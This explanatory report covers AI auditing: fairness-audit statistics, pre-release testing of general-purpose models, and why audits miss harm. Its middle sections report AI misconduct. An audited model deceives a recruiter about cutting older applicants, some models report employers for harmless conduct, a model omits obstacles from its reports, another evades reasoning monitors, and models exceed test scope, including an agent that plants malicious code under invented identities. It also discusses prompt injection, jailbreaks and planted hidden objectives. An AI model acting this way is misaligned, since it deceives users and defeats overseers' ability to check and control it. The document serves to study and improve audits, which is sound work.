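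### Measuring a gap between known groups

When the law names the groups, the auditor has to measure the gap between them but doesn't have to search for a group. Adaptive methods try to measure that gap with fewer queries.

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) asked how many queries an auditor needs to estimate the difference between two groups' selection rates to within ε. They assumed the auditor knows the distribution of applicants and the type of model, such as a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off. The company answers each query with a yes or no.

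Random sampling takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the margin of error. For a linear classifier, the auditor can use fewer queries by changing one feature at a time and repeatedly halving the range to find where the decision flips. If the features follow normal distributions, the number of queries is roughly proportional to the number of features. With 20 features and a margin of one percentage point, this method takes about a thousand queries, whereas random sampling could take more than ten thousand.

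Yan and Zhang also proved a limit on such savings. It depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs for which models of this type can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. If the number of queries is below a constant times the smaller of d and 1/ε², then for any strategy there is some model and some population on which the estimate misses by more than ε at least one time in eight. The proof applies when d is at least 1,600 and ε is at most 2.5 points. Large neural networks have a very large d, so 1/ε² is the smaller number, and no adaptive strategy can guarantee much improvement over random sampling. This is a worst-case result, so large savings may still be possible on the models that companies actually build.

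They considered a second goal, a set of queries that would keep the estimate accurate even if the company switched to another model that gave the same answers to those queries. Random queries can do this poorly. In one of their examples, the company could switch to a model that repeated every answer from the audit and still change the gap by up to 50 percentage points. In tests on criminal justice and school data with 20 to 120 queries, their method left less room for such changes than random sampling or a standard learning algorithm. This protection can take far more queries than measuring the gap once.

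### BAFA's savings on language models

BAFA (the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), the adaptive method that Hartmann and colleagues used on the hate-speech model, works on language models too complex for that kind of analysis. It measures the gap in AUC between two groups. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a hateful comment, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The auditor needs a large pool of cases with correct labels and known group membership, and the model has to return scores, not just decisions.

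BAFA trains two small stand-in models that both reproduce the scores seen so far to within a tolerance, one with the largest possible gap and the other with the smallest. The range between the two gaps shows how much uncertainty remains. BAFA then queries the cases where the two models disagree most, retrains the stand-ins, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

The researchers compared it with stratified sampling and with a random sampling plan based on Singh and colleagues' sample-size formulas. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below a target:

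| Audit | Target error | BAFA | Stratified | Sample-size plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 | 8,436 |
| Hate speech | 0.05 | 80 | 452 | 932 |
| Biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 | 5,396 |
| Biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 | 356 |

The first row's 41-fold saving came under favourable conditions. The researchers had deliberately given the hate speech model a large gap of about 0.14, and its architecture resembled that of BAFA's stand-ins. The stratified figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652 queries, so the true saving could be closer to nine times. In the more realistic biographies test, the commercial model GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's occupations. BAFA used about a fifth as many queries as stratified sampling at the stricter target, but it did worse than the simpler methods for the first 100 to 120 queries. The last row means little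 because the true gap was between about 0.02 and 0.045, so an auditor who guessed zero without sending any queries would have met the target.

A real auditor doesn't know the true gap, so they can't see when the error has fallen below 0.02 and must rely on BAFA's range. The range contained the true gap more than 95% of the time in the hate speech audit, but less often for the biographies. Hartmann and colleagues warn against treating the range as a guarantee when the stand-ins differ from the audited model. Retraining the stand-ins after every batch also takes a lot of computing, so the method is worthwhile mainly when queries are expensive or limited.

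### Stopping early with limited access

An auditor may only need to know whether a gap exceeds a legal tolerance. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) studied how soon an auditor can stop, and whether it helps to see more than the final decision. Their auditor takes cases in random order from a fixed pool, so only the stopping point depends on the results. After each case, the auditor divides how well the data fit the best explanation with a gap above 5 points by how well they fit the best explanation with a gap of 5 points or less. The auditor reports a violation if this ratio reaches 16, and compliance if it falls to about 0.21. If neither happens within 4,000 cases, the audit is inconclusive.

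The number of cases an audit needs depends most on the distance between the true gap and the tolerance. For a model that predicts incomes, the selection rates of men and women differed by 9.2 percentage points in one dataset, and the audit took 2,349 cases on average. In another dataset the gap was 17.2 points, and the audit took 191. Access to the model's logits, the raw numbers behind its decisions, cut these averages to 708 and 77. But an audit of logits tests whether the groups' average logits differ, which isn't quite the legal question, and using logits didn't reduce the number of cases for every measure of fairness.

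Stopping early also made the audit less likely to reach the right verdict. For the 9.2-point gap, the sequential audit was right in 75% of 20 runs and inconclusive in the rest, while a test that always used 4,000 cases was right every time. In one dataset, the gap between how often the model correctly identified men and women with high incomes was 7.5 points. The sequential audit of that gap was inconclusive in 80% of runs, while a fixed test of all 3,362 available cases was right every time. A regulator who expects many systems to fall near the tolerance would save little by letting auditors stop early.

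These audits don't have the e-process's guarantee because the auditor picks the best-fitting violation after seeing the data, which resembles betting after the result is known. Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat the stopping values as working thresholds and don't promise exact error rates. In one setting, the audit wrongly failed a compliant model in 2 of 20 runs, but 20 runs are too few to show whether the real false alarm rate is above 5%.

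### Bias probes for many groups

Companies may refuse to answer thousands of queries because an auditor, or someone posing as one, could use the answers to copy the model. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) looked for a way to measure the largest gap among several groups while revealing less. Their auditor submits one case from each group at a time and receives only the differences between the decisions. For one man and one woman, the answer is 1 if the model selects only the man, −1 if it selects only the woman, and 0 if it treats them alike. From these answers the auditor learns a "bias probe", a function that predicts the differences for new combinations of people. The probe can also show where the gaps are largest, for instance among defendants with several earlier arrests.

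The number of queries an auditor needs depends on how complicated the possible patterns of differences are. One measure of this is the multi-star number, the size of the largest set of queries in which each query could be the only one to expose a departure from some reference pattern, so that an auditor who skips it might miss the departure. Ajarra and Basu prove that this number limits how far any strategy can reduce the number of queries, and that their algorithm comes close to the limit when the auditor wants high precision. They also give an example in which learning the probe is strictly easier than reconstructing the model.

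The method only partly protects the model against copying. An answer of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions, so the method hides individual decisions only when the model treats the two people alike. The paper's proof that extraction is hard concerns finding a small set of queries that would tell every candidate model apart. A thief who wants only an approximate copy may not need to find such a set.

Ajarra and Basu also consider a company that lies to hide a gap. Their auditor asks about many similar cases and takes the most common answer, which works if the company falsifies fewer than half of its answers and the model treats similar cases alike. In a test on data about criminal defendants, where the company could falsify 40% of answers, the auditor's average error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, while the error of an auditor who tried to reconstruct the model rose from 0 to 0.074. But the test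 had only five runs, and the theoretical guarantee requires many repetitions. For an audit of 1,000 queries with a 5% chance of failure, each query must be repeated about 530 times if the company can falsify 40% of answers, and about 34 times if it can falsify 10%.

### How much is a pass worth?

A confirmed failure mode refutes the claim that a system is robust, however the auditor found it, because the bet is valid whether the lead came from a former employee's tip or a clever algorithm. The refutation still has a false alarm rate of up to 5% and depends on correct scoring. If the experts who labelled the clinical notes made mistakes in the difficult categories, for example, some of the model's apparent failures were labelling errors.

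Engineers may not learn what to fix from this result, either. The auditor can spread bets over several subgroups and reach 20 without strong evidence that the model fails any one of them. To say that the model fails career changers in particular, the auditor should test that subgroup separately on new cases.

A pass depends much more on how the auditor searches. In the science experiment, auditors that sampled evenly across subgroups often passed systems that were failing in chemistry. Their conclusion was formally correct, because the systems had passed those audits, but a customer who read "passed" as "robust" would have been wrong. Testing more cases doesn't protect against this, since an auditor with a weak strategy can pass a faulty system as easily after 200 cases as after 100.

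This asymmetry comes from searching an unlimited collection of subgroups, and it mostly disappears when the standard specifies the groups. If the tolerance is 5 points and a valid confidence interval for the gap between men and women runs from 1 to 3, the auditor has good evidence of compliance. An interval from 7 to 9 would be equally good evidence of a violation. Regulators who want a pass to be good evidence of compliance should list the groups that matter most and require enough cases from each, then add an adaptive search for problems that nobody listed.

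The auditor could measure what that open-ended search can find. The company would plant a fault, for example by making a copy of the CV model misread 40% of career changers' CVs, and ask an auditor who doesn't know about it to search. If the auditor found faults of this size in 45 of 50 such trials, a pass on the real system would be fairly strong evidence against similar faults. Planted faults may be easier to predict than natural ones, so the trials should include some faults copied from failures in earlier systems.

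## How are general-purpose models audited before release?

A CV-screening model has one task, so an auditor can collect CVs, decide which applicants it should select and count its mistakes. A general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT drafts letters, answers medical questions, writes software and, with the right tools, sends emails and runs commands on a computer. Nobody can list the inputs it will receive, so auditors have no fixed population to sample. Many requests also have no single correct answer. For example, refusing to explain how a poison works might prevent a murder or hinder a novelist's research. The possible harms range from slightly biased advice to assistance with a biological weapon, so auditors can't set one acceptable failure rate for all of them.

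Few laws state what a general-purpose model must not do, so companies audit mostly against their own policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds, High and Critical, for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Anthropic has a similar policy. A model that reaches a threshold hasn't failed, but the company has to add safeguards, so the audit covers both what the model can do and whether the safeguards work. Companies publish the results in a system card, a long report released with the model.

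### Behavioural test suites

The cheapest method is to run a fixed set of prompts and grade the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one main suite, made up of conversations modelled on real ones that earlier models handled badly. A grader checks whether each response breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI switches off the finished product's filters so that the score reflects only the model. It also counts refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The error rates don't describe ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the cases for their difficulty.

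Fixed sets of tests become less informative as models improve. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or email, because recent models nearly always passed. OpenAI also tests jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. It took half of these prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data, to check that the tested model had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks.

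A model that scores well can still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in one test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 19% chance (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and about an 88% chance in 1,000. For this reason, OpenAI also reports results by number of attempts in a separate jailbreak test, where the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts.

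Simple mistakes can also make a test suite's results wrong. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a medical test, 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

### Human red teaming

Red teamers try to make a model misbehave and change tactics when it resists. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 crowd workers make 38,961 attacks on several models in conversation. Crowd workers can tell when a model is abusive but not whether its advice on growing a virus would work, so companies now also hire specialists for the most dangerous subjects.

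Specialists can attack the safeguards or measure how much the model helps them. Anthropic measured how much Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, helped experts. Teams of experts worked on demanding scientific problems with the model's help, and graders scored their reports. One problem involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise said they could not have finished within 16 hours on their own.

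Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees but reasonably complains that nobody has said what score would have crossed it. The figures are also estimates by graders and participants, who could easily be wrong about how they would have managed without the model.

### Automated auditors

A human red teamer might hold a few dozen conversations a day. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses one language model to audit another. The user writes a seed instruction of a few sentences. An auditor model turns it into a scenario and converses with the model being audited, and a judge model grades the transcript.

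Suppose the seed is to test whether a recruitment assistant will help hide age discrimination. The auditor invents a food company, writes instructions for the target model, and gives the target imaginary tools for searching files and sending email. When the target searches the applicant files, the auditor makes up the contents, including a note in which a manager tells staff to drop anyone over 50. The auditor then poses as a busy recruiter who hasn't seen the note and asks for a shortlist. The target removes four older applicants and tells the recruiter that it cut the weakest candidates.

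The auditor can now rewind the conversation, delete the note and send the request again. If the four applicants stay on the list, the note probably made the difference. Finally, the judge reads the transcript against a list of behaviours and scores each from 1 to 10. It might give this one an 8 for deceiving the user and quote the sentence about the weakest candidates. A researcher would then read the highest-scoring transcripts, since the judge may have misinterpreted them.

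Anthropic's first trial used 111 seeds on 14 models. It included scenarios in which a model discovers wrongdoing by its employer and can report it. Some models tried to report companies for plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets, which testing only serious crimes would not have revealed. These models seemed to respond more to the story's pattern than to any harm done.

Petri tests many behaviours in little depth. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months after Petri, generates many scenarios to measure how often a single behaviour appears. An updated Petri followed in January 2026 with more seed instructions and a filter for unrealistic scenarios. None of these tools samples from real use, so a rate of 5% means that the behaviour appeared in 5% of the auditor's own scenarios.

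Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 also examined the model's internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge again gave scores from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the readings linked an internal state to a concrete choice. On that scale, 43% of transcripts showed the model treating the situation as a test and acting on it.

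### How often the graders are wrong

Automated audits depend on judges that make mistakes. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues compared automatic graders with the majority verdict of three human experts on 300 answers. The best grader, Llama-3-70B, agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time. It wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless answers and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones. Newer models are probably better judges, but they also have to grade longer and subtler transcripts. When Anthropic compared Bloom's scores with human scores, the best judge's rankings correlated at 0.86 with the human rankings.

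False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. If 1% of answers are harmful, a grader with the *JailbreakBench* error rates flags 0.01 × 0.945 + 0.99 × 0.116, or about 12.4% of them. Fewer than one flag in twelve is correct. An auditor who knows the grader's error rates can correct the total:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

This gives 1% again, but a small error in the false alarm rate changes the result a lot. If the auditor thought the rate was 10.6% instead of 11.6%, the answer would be about 2.2%. For rare behaviour, it is safer to have people check every flag and a random sample of unflagged answers to estimate how many the grader missed.

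### Planting a flaw to test the auditors

Planted faults can show how much a clean audit is worth, and researchers have tried them on language models.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed quirk was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these quirks and to conceal that it was doing so. It learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model, and also exploited quirks that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit.

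Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with a model that had a hidden objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. This supports giving auditors deeper access, but four teams are a very small sample, and because the fourth lacked both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much each helped. The search was also easier than it might be in practice, because the training documents described the model's quirks in plain language, which would not happen with a flaw that arose by accident.

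Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same puzzle to an AI agent in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). A single investigation found the objective 13% of the time. When another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. A second kind of agent, which held hundreds of conversations and looked for anything odd, found 7 of 10 planted quirks. These were useful results for a tool that a company can run overnight, but a clean report from one investigation would have been very weak evidence that the model had no such objective.

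*AuditBench* (2026) extends the method to 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and doesn't admit to it when asked. An investigating agent tried to identify each behaviour with different sets of tools. Tools that worked well on their own often did little to help the agent. It did best when it could have other models write varied prompts for the target, which needs only black-box access. Tools that read internal activity helped in some cases but were less useful overall. Deep access had helped the human teams more, so its value seems to depend on whether the auditor knows how to use it.

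Models that had learned the behaviour from documents were easier to catch than models that had learned it from example conversations, and extra training against confession made all of them harder to catch. Because detection depended on the training method, a score on *AuditBench* does not show how likely an audit is to find a natural flaw. The score is still useful for comparing auditing tools, and a developer that relies on an automated audit could report how the same tool performs on planted flaws.

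### One release from test to launch

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the findings in the model's system card. Two outside organisations have also published their own results: SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Tester | Subject | Result | What followed |
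|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity | Critical threshold met | Stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry | High threshold met | Stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | High threshold met, a first for a public OpenAI model | More monitoring |
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks | Less resistant than before | OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses |
| OpenAI | Honesty about its work | More likely to leave out known obstacles | OpenAI disclosed it and released the model |
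| SecureBio | Evading DNA screening | One version refused only 2.1% of requests | OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them |
| AISI | Attacks on a company network | Succeeded in 12 of 12 tests | Published two weeks after release |

SecureBio's finding had the clearest effect. Companies that make DNA to order screen the requested sequences for dangerous ones, and SecureBio's test asks the model to help someone get past that screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the team received access on October 26 and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With the outer filters off, earlier models had refused every request, but this one hardly ever refused. OpenAI sent updated versions on November 6, and SecureBio delivered its final report a week later.

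In the full product, the filters blocked every request throughout. The fault still mattered because attackers can sometimes get past filters, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers. The 100% after the repair comes from the benchmark that had exposed the fault, not from new requests, so the repair may be less complete than it looks.

SecureBio also found that GPT-6.2 Astra answered about 61% of questions correctly on a difficult virology test, only three points more than GPT-6 Astra. The expert baseline is 21.6%. Auditors can use such a test to confirm that a model has a dangerous ability, but a small rise in the score is weak evidence about whether the danger has grown.

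AISI built its network without a deliberate weakness and tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The model succeeded in all 12 tests, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, by the same reasoning as for tests without failures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 tests before an equipment problem stopped the twelfth, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The results therefore distinguish both newer models from GPT-5.6 Sol but don't show which of the two is better.

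OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite these results. It put safeguards on the dangerous capabilities, fixed some faults and disclosed others. The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one of the disclosed faults, that the model left out obstacles when reporting on a task. Mowshowitz is more worried by the finding that the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and sees no plan to fix this.

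Test results have led to restrictions on other launches. Anthropic judged an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, too capable for general release and gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. It releases the current generation as one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for Mythos. An audit of such a model has to cover both versions, because testing only with the safeguards on would reveal little about what approved users can do.

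### What outside testers get to see and publish

SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one with no biological safeguards. Outside testers need a version like this to find out what the model could do if its safeguards failed. OpenAI suggested ways to get the model to perform its best, but SecureBio chose its own methods and compared its work with a published standard for independent assessments.

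METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, had a narrower arrangement for Mythos 5.2. It worked without payment, used the same kind of interface as customers, and received some further information from a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR discloses this, which is more than many auditors do, but readers can't tell what Anthropic changed.

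By September 23, METR had judged the model a substantial step up from its predecessor on tasks whose results a computer can check, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. In October, METR made a separate assessment using much more internal information, and in the published summary it refers readers to that assessment for its broader view. According to Mowshowitz, the later report estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. He cites this estimate in objecting to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the company's threshold for automated research.

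The estimate of 1.9 is close to a threshold Anthropic has used. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 called the model's research abilities limited, partly because the pace of development had not shown a sustained doubling. The true figure might be as high as 3, so we can't tell from the estimate whether the company has reached a doubling. Access matters for this kind of audit, because METR could not have estimated the effect on a company's research by sending prompts to the model.

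Brundage and colleagues observe that companies negotiate each of these arrangements privately. The public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

### Government testers

AISI is the most active government tester of frontier models. Besides its cyber work, it tests how models behave when nobody seems to be in control. The system cards for Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra include sections on its findings. Developers give it access voluntarily, as became clear after one of its tests went wrong.

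AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes an agent that tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic paused some external cyber tests and did not give AISI the next model, Mythos 5.1, before release.

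Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that a private partner had accidentally connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A wider search of 481 million found no others as serious.

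These incidents were partly failures of containment, but they were also evidence about the models. They led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" for Mythos 5.1. Keeping the model from the institute may have been prudent while the two sides repaired their safeguards, but it also removed an independent check when Anthropic had become less sure of its own checks.

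In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. It had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and later found new vulnerabilities in the released product, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). The government can also influence a launch informally. OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and, at their request, first released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. The request did not set a public standard for the model to meet.

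### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this testing compulsory for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks they find. Providers may do the testing themselves.

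Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to use qualified external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The second exception could weaken the rule considerably as long as good evaluators are scarce.

In September 2024, Australia's government proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for general-purpose models and AI used in high-risk settings. These would have required developers to test a model before release, monitor it afterwards and show through a conformity assessment that they had complied. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead.

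### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" can mean that a tester spent a week sending prompts or that they spent months inside the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers would know how much confidence a report deserves.

At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors mostly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At AAL-2 they have more access to non-public information, trust the company's statements less and consider risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-3 they assume still less, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers.

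SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra seems closest to AAL-1, because it examined one kind of risk in versions that OpenAI supplied. METR's October assessment, which used internal information about how Anthropic does research, came somewhat closer to AAL-2.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, so a months-long audit of each would delay the second or arrive too late. Under the proposal, auditors would examine slow-changing things, such as governance, at intervals and carry out shorter reviews for new releases and serious incidents. This is workable, but it gives the least time to new versions, and the fault SecureBio found was in a version that existed for less than two weeks. Brundage and colleagues also want ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but say these still have to be found.

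Companies also worry about secrecy. They already show confidential records to financial auditors and possible buyers, and an AI company could let a few auditors read its most sensitive material on site under a strict agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that the auditors are not allowed to see. The public would receive a shortened report, while the board and sometimes a regulator would read the full one. The comparison with financial audits has limits, though, because stolen model weights, unlike leaked accounts, might be used to attack a power grid.

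The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. A full audit needs people who understand model testing, security and corporate governance, and AI companies want to hire many of the same people. Brundage and colleagues suggest joint teams from several organisations, an accreditation scheme, legal protection for good-faith testers and a body to oversee auditors, like the one for financial auditors in the United States. They also suggest that insurers and government buyers create demand by asking for audits. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI systems and would gain from that demand. Their case for outside scrutiny is still sound, but governments should be careful not to require more audits than competent people can perform, because that would probably lead to quick, cheap audits that find nothing.

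## Why can a system pass its audit and still cause harm?

In September 2020, Twitter users complained that the site's photo previews favoured white faces over Black ones. Since 2018, Twitter had cropped large photos with a model that predicted where people would look first. The model gave each part of a photo a saliency score, and the software centred the preview on the highest-scoring point. If a photo showed two people far apart, the preview might include only one of them. NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020) describes a photo of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell whose preview showed McConnell. Twitter said it had tested the model and found no evidence of racial or gender bias.

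### Twitter's two tests

Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes the test Twitter ran before launching its image-cropping system. In each trial, Twitter combined two faces from different groups in one image, in random order, and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. It ran 200 trials for each of four comparisons: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female.

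After the complaints, three Twitter employees ran a much larger test, described in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They compared four groups (Black women, Black men, white women and white men) two at a time, drawing 10,000 random pairs of celebrity photos for each comparison. A model with no preference would choose each group half the time. The table gives the results Twitter published in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). The last column estimates how likely a preference of that size would be to reach statistical significance in a test of 200 pairs.

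| Comparison | Favoured group | How often the model chose it | Chance of detection with 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Women | 58% | About 60% |
| Black and white people | White people | 54% | About 20% |
| Black and white women | White women | 57% | About 50% |
| Black and white men | White men | 52% | Under 10% |

With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the first test would usually have missed a racial preference of 4 points. That test also compared race and sex separately. The largest gap Yee and colleagues found was between white women and Black men, where the model chose the white woman 63.5% of the time.

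The choice of photos mattered too. Yee and colleagues suspect that the model favoured high contrast, and most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds. When a Twitter user informally tested the model with faces on a plain white background, it favoured Black faces. A test with the wrong mix of backgrounds could therefore give a misleading result, however many photos it used.

Neither test measured all the harm that Twitter's photo-cropping software could cause. The software always cropped around the highest-scoring point, so a tiny difference in scores could give one person the whole preview every time anyone posted the photo. Users would have had no say in who was cut out even if the model had chosen each group exactly half the time. In May 2021, Twitter began showing photos of standard shapes in full.

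A larger sample would have solved the first test's main problem. But an audit can also miss harm for reasons that more test cases of the same kind won't fix: the auditor sees too little of the system, the system responds differently to the auditor than to other users, or something changes after the audit.

### Limited access

An auditor with black-box access has to guess which inputs might cause a rare failure. Casper and colleagues argue that this is too unreliable for a rigorous audit. An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that cause a failure. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by doing this on an open model and then trying the same prompts on the closed ones.

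White-box auditors can also train the model further. Training on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a language model's refusals and so reveal dangerous knowledge that prompts alone don't bring out. That matters if someone might steal the weights, or if the company lets customers train the model themselves.

Casper and colleagues give another example, an audit for sycophancy, meaning a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can compare the answers given to conservative and liberal users but can't try every question. A white-box auditor can check whether the model's internal activity represents a user's politics. If it doesn't, the model is unlikely to tailor its answers to those politics on any question. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for reading internal activity are still imperfect.

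The usual reply is that a system affects people through its outputs. A rejection harms an applicant regardless of the model's weights. Cen and Alur add that a black-box audit doesn't have to be redesigned whenever the developer changes the model's architecture. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

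A system causes harm through its outputs, but an auditor sees only a small sample of them and has to predict the rest. A good sample is enough for common behaviour, such as how often a CV model selects women. For rare or hidden behaviour, information about how the model works internally and how it was trained can show the auditor where to look, as it probably did for the teams that found the planted flaw in the experiment.

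Cen and Alur's own example also supports wider access. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the weighting in 2017 could have asked about it before anyone had measured its effects.

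Casper and colleagues propose reducing the risk of leaks with secure rooms and with software that lets auditors run white-box tests without copying the weights. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, so on-site inspection of sensitive technology has a precedent.

### Answers meant only for the auditor

If the owner of an AI system can tell which queries come from the auditor, the owner can change the answers to those queries and leave the real system as it was. Cen and Alur write that human recruiters can misreport their preferences to an auditor, while the results of a black-box AI audit are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, but this guarantee fails when the owner can identify the auditor's queries.

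*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a tool for searching advertisements on Meta's platforms. Japanese regulators used it to look for scams. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that the regulators searched for, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators' searches then made the platforms look freer of scams than they were.

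Faking a fairness audit can take very few false answers. Suppose d is the true gap between two groups' selection rates, ε is the permitted gap, and n is the number of test cases from the smaller group. The owner has to falsify at least

(d − ε) × n

answers, rounded up. If the audit uses 200 men and 200 women, the true gap is 6 percentage points and the limit is 5, two false answers are enough. If it uses 360 men and 40 women, one is enough.

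The auditor can include canaries, which are queries whose true answers the auditor already knows. If the owner falsifies 2 of 400 answers and can't recognise the canaries, the auditor has only a 2.5% chance of catching the falsification with five canaries, and a 22% chance with 50. These chances rise if the owner falsifies more answers.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has a dataset with correct labels and accepts the system's answers as honest if they match the labels reasonably well. If the system's owner knows this dataset, it can always find answers that look both fair and honest, so a public benchmark gives no protection. A private dataset gives more protection, because an owner who falsifies answers without knowing the labels may give too many that don't match them.

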